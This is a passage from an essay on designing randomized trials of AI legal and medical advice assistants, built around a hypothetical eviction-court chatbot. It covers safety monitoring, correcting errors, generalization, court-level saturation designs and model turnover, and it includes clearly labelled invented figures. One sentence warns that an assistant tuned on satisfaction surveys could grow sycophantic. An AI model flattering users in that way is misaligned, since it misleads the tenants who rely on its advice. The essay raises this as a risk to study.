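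The simplest solution is to test the safeguards the institution will keep. If the court plans to run the assistant with a filter, the trial should use that filter too and log what it blocks. The report should list any protection added for the trial and how many times it was used in each arm. Many studies report less than this. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that the depth of safety reporting varied considerably.

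### When to stop, and when to correct an answer

Researchers need one rule for stopping a conversation and another for stopping the trial. The doctors who watched AMIE had to interrupt if they saw:

- an immediate risk that someone would harm herself or others
- serious distress caused by the chatbot
- potential for medical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

They never had to, but with 100 conversations the true rate could still be around 3%. These patients also had an appointment within five days, so the result is weak evidence about people who have only the chatbot.

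Brodeur and colleagues paused the study after the first ten patients and reviewed every transcript before enrolling more. The eviction trial should do the same. After that, a committee with no stake in the assistant should check the severe harms in each arm at set times and decide whether to continue. If the assistant repeats a dangerous error, such as counting weekends wrongly in a deadline, the committee should be able to pause enrollment at once, without waiting for a significance test.

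A researcher who sees that the assistant has given a tenant the wrong deadline should tell her while she can still file, because her home matters more than a clean measurement. In the AMIE study, supervisors spoke to each patient straight after the conversation with the chatbot so that they could correct any errors. In one case, the chatbot had described a past operation as upcoming.

This duty is hard to meet if nobody reads the transcripts until the trial is over. Software can help by flagging conversations for a person to review. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. Two hours is fast enough for a court form due next week, but not for chest pain. In the eviction trial, a program could compare every date the assistant gives with the date in the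 court file and alert a lawyer when they differ. The consent form would have to mention this monitoring.

Each correction may hide a harm that would have happened outside the trial. Researchers should keep the tenants who received corrections in the analysis, then repeat it assuming that all of them would have defaulted. With 12 corrections among 795 tenants, this could raise the default rate in the assistant's arm by at most 1.5 percentage points. If the assistant still does better, the corrections don't explain its success.

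## Whether a result holds for other people, institutions and models

Suppose the eviction trial shows that offering the assistant cuts defaults by five percentage points, and a court in another state wants to know whether it can expect the same. Random assignment made the trial's two arms similar to each other, but tenants in the other state may differ from both. The answer depends mostly on who entered the trial, how the first court treats tenants without help, and which model the assistant used. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating such limits with the result by naming the people, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the outcome and the period. By that standard, "AI advice prevents defaults" is too broad a conclusion to draw from even a very good trial.

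### Who took part

People who enter a trial are often easier to reach than those who don't. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that researchers in the New York Housing Court trial made offers to tenants who were already waiting in line outside the court clerk's office. These tenants were organized and motivated enough to turn up, so we learn little from the trial about what a lawyer could do for tenants who stay at home.

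Sometimes a trial includes every relevant kind of person, but in the wrong proportions. Researchers can then reweight the result. Suppose the offer cuts defaults by 2 percentage points among tenants who are confident chatbot users and by 12 points among the others. If 70% of the trial's participants are confident users, the average effect is:

*0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 points*

If only 30% of tenants in the other state are confident users, the estimate for that state is:

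*0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12 = 9 points*

This assumes that each group gains as much in the other state as it did in the trial, which could easily be false. The less confident users in the trial had volunteered to try an AI assistant, and similar people who would never volunteer may ignore the offer. If less confident people in the other state gain only 4 points, the true effect there is 3.4 points, which is smaller than the effect in the trial rather than nearly twice as large.

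Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then relies heavily on the smaller group. With 795 people per arm and a 40% default rate without the assistant, the 95% interval for the trial's average runs from about 0 to 10 points, and the interval for the reweighted average runs from about 3 to 15. The 10-point difference between the two groups has an interval of roughly 0 to 20, so the groups may differ very little. Reweighting cannot produce an estimate for people who are entirely missing from the trial, such as tenants who speak a language the assistant doesn't offer.

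Starting with a broader group is better. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest taking everyone who enters a court system without a lawyer and randomly choosing whom to contact with an offer. The provider then "chases" the client instead of waiting for a call. They were considering this for bankruptcy courts, where people who file alone must give a phone number. Many people contacted might refuse, so the trial would have to be larger. It would still miss anyone who never reaches the court, such as a tenant who moves out when the landlord first threatens to sue.

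### How the institution treats people without help

If every tenant in the trial went through the same court, reweighting can't correct for how that court works. For example, no assistant can cut defaults by nine percentage points in a court where only 5% of tenants default. Full representation by a lawyer kept many tenants in their homes in one Massachusetts court and made no detectable difference in another, and the effect of AI advice could vary as much between courts.

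Help could even hurt people in some courts. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that some people might win alone but lose with a lawyer, because a judge who carefully questions people without lawyers may leave the questioning to the lawyer when there is one. A judge who reads a polished, AI-written answer might also assume that the tenant can manage the hearing. The tenant would then get less help from the judge and none from the chatbot during the hearing.

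Researchers should therefore include several courts that differ in how they treat unassisted tenants, and record how often those tenants lose by default, whether clerks explain the forms, and how many questions the judge asks. With three or four courts, researchers probably can't tell which of these differences matters, but they can see whether the effect of the AI advice varies widely.

### When everyone uses AI

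A trial of a few hundred tenants adds little to the court's workload. Suppose the offer cuts defaults by 6.75 percentage points. Among 795 tenants, that means about 54 more contested cases. If each takes half an hour of a judge's time, the court needs 27 extra hours over the year. If the court instead makes the offer to 20,000 tenants, it gets 1,350 more contested cases. These would take one judge about 17 weeks of full-time work, and everybody would wait longer unless the court hired someone.

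This is a form of interference, since helping one tenant changes how long another waits. An ordinary trial can't detect it because tenants in both arms join the same queue, and a delay that affects both equally doesn't show up in the difference between them.

Institutions already report this kind of strain, including US federal courts, where more people now file without a lawyer. In the UK, claims to employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) puts the backlog at about 70,000 by the end of June 2026, but notes that judges call the evidence about AI's role anecdotal. Layoffs or changes in the law could explain part of the rise. TechRadar's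 *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that complaints to British public bodies have become longer and more numerous, while staff have no extra budget to deal with them. Some researchers call this "agentic flooding", according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper summarizing a Guardian article.

Institutions and opponents then adapt:

- Wiltshire Council in England is exploring AI tools for answering its complaints (Eichler (2026), in *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge*, describes the plan).
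- In Canada, Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports a warning to litigants from Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court.
- Lawyers for mortgage companies say that recent suits contain invented citations and discredited arguments, as Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*.
- In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defense lawyers advise companies to assess every such suit early, in the same way, to control costs.

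Landlords and creditors can use AI too. If it lets a landlord prepare an eviction case in minutes, he may sue over smaller debts. But a landlord who expects every tenant to answer may stop filing weak cases, which would help even tenants who have never used a chatbot. In a small trial, landlords don't know which tenants have the assistant, so they have no reason to change which cases they file.

### Randomizing courts and the share offered help

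To measure these effects, researchers have to change what happens in a whole court. In the simplest design, they randomly assign some courts to offer the assistant to every tenant and others to offer it to none, then compare all the tenants in the two groups. The difference includes the effects of any delay and of any change in how local landlords behave.

In a more informative design, researchers also vary the share of tenants who get an offer. They randomly assign courts to offer the assistant to none, a quarter or three quarters of their tenants, then use a lottery to pick the tenants within each court. Economists call this a randomized saturation design. Here are some invented results:

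| Share of the court's tenants with an offer | Keep their homes, with an offer | Keep their homes, without an offer | Keep their homes, all tenants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 47% | 39% | 41% |
| 75% | 43% | 35% | 41% |

In both kinds of court with offers, tenants offered the assistant do eight percentage points better than tenants without an offer, and an ordinary trial would measure the benefit as eight points. But tenants as a group do only one point better than in courts without the assistant. In courts where three quarters of tenants have an offer, five of the eight points come from losses among the rest, whose success rate falls from 40% to 35%, perhaps because landlords concede more to tenants who fight and press harder against everyone else. In courts where only a quarter have an offer, such losses account for one of the eight points.

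The design needs many courts. Suppose each court has 100 tenants without an offer, and results within a court have a correlation of 0.02. Detecting the fall from 40% to 35% among those tenants would take about 44 courts in each group, and detecting the one-point gain for all tenants would take hundreds. Researchers with fewer courts can still look for large harms to people without help, but a null result wouldn't rule out smaller ones.

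Researchers must also choose units that are large enough. *Principles and Guidelines* advises matching the unit of randomization to the way people affect one another. If the same landlords sue in five neighboring courts, they may change their behavior in all five, so researchers should assign all five as one unit. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company chose the order of regions by lottery, it could provide far more units than researchers could recruit themselves.

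### When a case changes the rules

Studies that count individual cases can't measure efforts to change the system itself. Greiner and Pattanayak consider this by far the most important limit of such studies.

Their own trial contained an example. One of the 78 claimants with an offer from the Harvard students was receiving full unemployment benefits when she took a seasonal part-time job, and the agency reduced her benefits to reflect the pay. She then lost the job through her own fault, and under the agency's regulations the reduction continued indefinitely. The students appealed within the agency and then went to court, and the agency agreed to revise the regulations so that the reduction would end on the date when the seasonal job would have ended anyway.

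The trial counted this as one person's case. The revised rule also covered later claimants in the same position, with or without a lawyer. A benefit that reaches both arms doesn't show up as a difference between them. Greiner and Pattanayak also couldn't tell whether any case in the comparison arm had led to a similar change.

AI advice could change legal rules for better or worse. If thousands of tenants raise the same defense, an appeal court may settle the question for everyone. A court that receives too many filings may instead adopt page limits or stricter screening, which would also burden people who write their own. Researchers can list the appeals and rule changes that arise from cases in each arm and estimate how many people each one affects, but important rulings are too rare to compare statistically. Greiner and Pattanayak think that trials can still help clarify whether targeted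 test cases could change the rules more cheaply than a general service does. They caution that a handful of test cases may not produce a lasting change.

### When a trial outlasts its model

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that randomized trials usually take one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace their models every six to nine months. The paper analyzes 11,628 records of medical research on LLMs, including 84 randomized trials. Among the trials that named a model, the median trial appeared 21 months after the model's release, compared with three months for preprints. In 62% of these trials, the developer had stopped updating that family of models. Only half of the records identified the model version.

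Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. Among studies of model families still in development, randomized trials tested models no older than other studies did. But only 22 trials fell into that group, which weakens this evidence. Also, a trial that began with the newest model counts as a trial of a discontinued one if the developer drops the model before the results appear. So slow research may explain more of the gap than they suggest.

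If an old model did badly because it gave wrong advice, its developer has a good argument that the result doesn't apply to a new model. The argument is much weaker if people left out crucial facts or didn't act on correct advice. In the example where each of the five steps from question to court result succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed for 33% of tenants. A new model that always answers correctly would raise that only to 41% (0.8^4) if the other four steps stayed the same. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) similarly warn in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that even doctors may not get the full benefit of a superhuman model without special training.

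But the other steps may change. A newer model may ask for missing facts and end with one clear instruction. If that raised the first and third steps to 95% as well, all five would succeed for 58% of tenants. Users also learn, and one of Paskov and colleagues' experts expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but possibly much more after six months of practice. Because both models and users change, the Oxford study is a poor basis for estimating how often people lose correct answers now, though its failures are a good reason to test whether they still do.

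Testing a new model on the questions from an old trial can mislead because, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains, people change what they ask after seeing how a model answers. Suppose the old model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, while the new one answers 92% and 60% correctly. Users of the old model have learned to ask mostly easy questions, and only 10% of theirs are hard. Users of the new model ask hard questions 40% of the time. The new model would then answer about 89% of the old trial's questions correctly, but only about 79% of the questions its own users ask.

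| Share of answers that are correct (invented) | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models get the old users' questions | 86% | 89% |
| Each model gets its own users' questions | 86% | 79% |

The two tests rank the models differently, and neither shows which model's users are better off. Users of the new model get more wrong answers, but they may also solve problems that users of the old model never raised. Researchers would need a new trial to compare what happens to the two groups.

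### Trials that keep up with new models

Several recent proposals would let a trial continue as models change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest testing a service in which the model is a replaceable part. Rosenthal and colleagues go further with "dynamic deployment", which would keep updating the AI during the trial, using signals such as patients' results and user feedback. They would judge the whole system, including its users and interface, by its results.

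This suits a hospital or court that plans to keep updating its software. However, Rosenthal and colleagues also allow such a system to run without a comparison arm, and then nobody can tell whether results improved because of the AI or because the cases got easier. They also list satisfaction surveys as a possible signal, and an eviction assistant that learned from those could become more sycophantic during the trial.

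A platform trial gives researchers more control. *Platform trials*, a review for doctors who care for surgical patients, defines it as a trial with a master protocol that lets researchers add or remove treatments. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes adding each new version of an AI model as an arm and retiring old versions. Another review, *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an unvalidated update may endanger patients.

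For the eviction assistant, the court could keep one arm that receives only the leaflet and give another arm the current version of the assistant. Each new version would have to pass tests on invented cases before tenants used it. Researchers would compare each version's users only with tenants in the leaflet arm who entered the trial during the same months.

Frequent model updates leave fewer tenants to test each version. If 795 tenants a year enter each arm and the model changes halfway through, the researchers have 80% power to detect a fall in defaults of about 9.5 percentage points for either version, compared with 6.75 if one version runs all year. They can combine the two periods for a more precise average, but that average may not show that one version worked well and the other badly.

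The leaflet-only arm also becomes harder to justify if the assistant clearly does better. The court could drop that arm and compare each new version of the assistant with the previous one. It would then learn which version is better, but not whether the assistant still helps once most tenants have a good chatbot of their own. A staged rollout, in which courts receive the assistant in random order, could answer that until every court has it.
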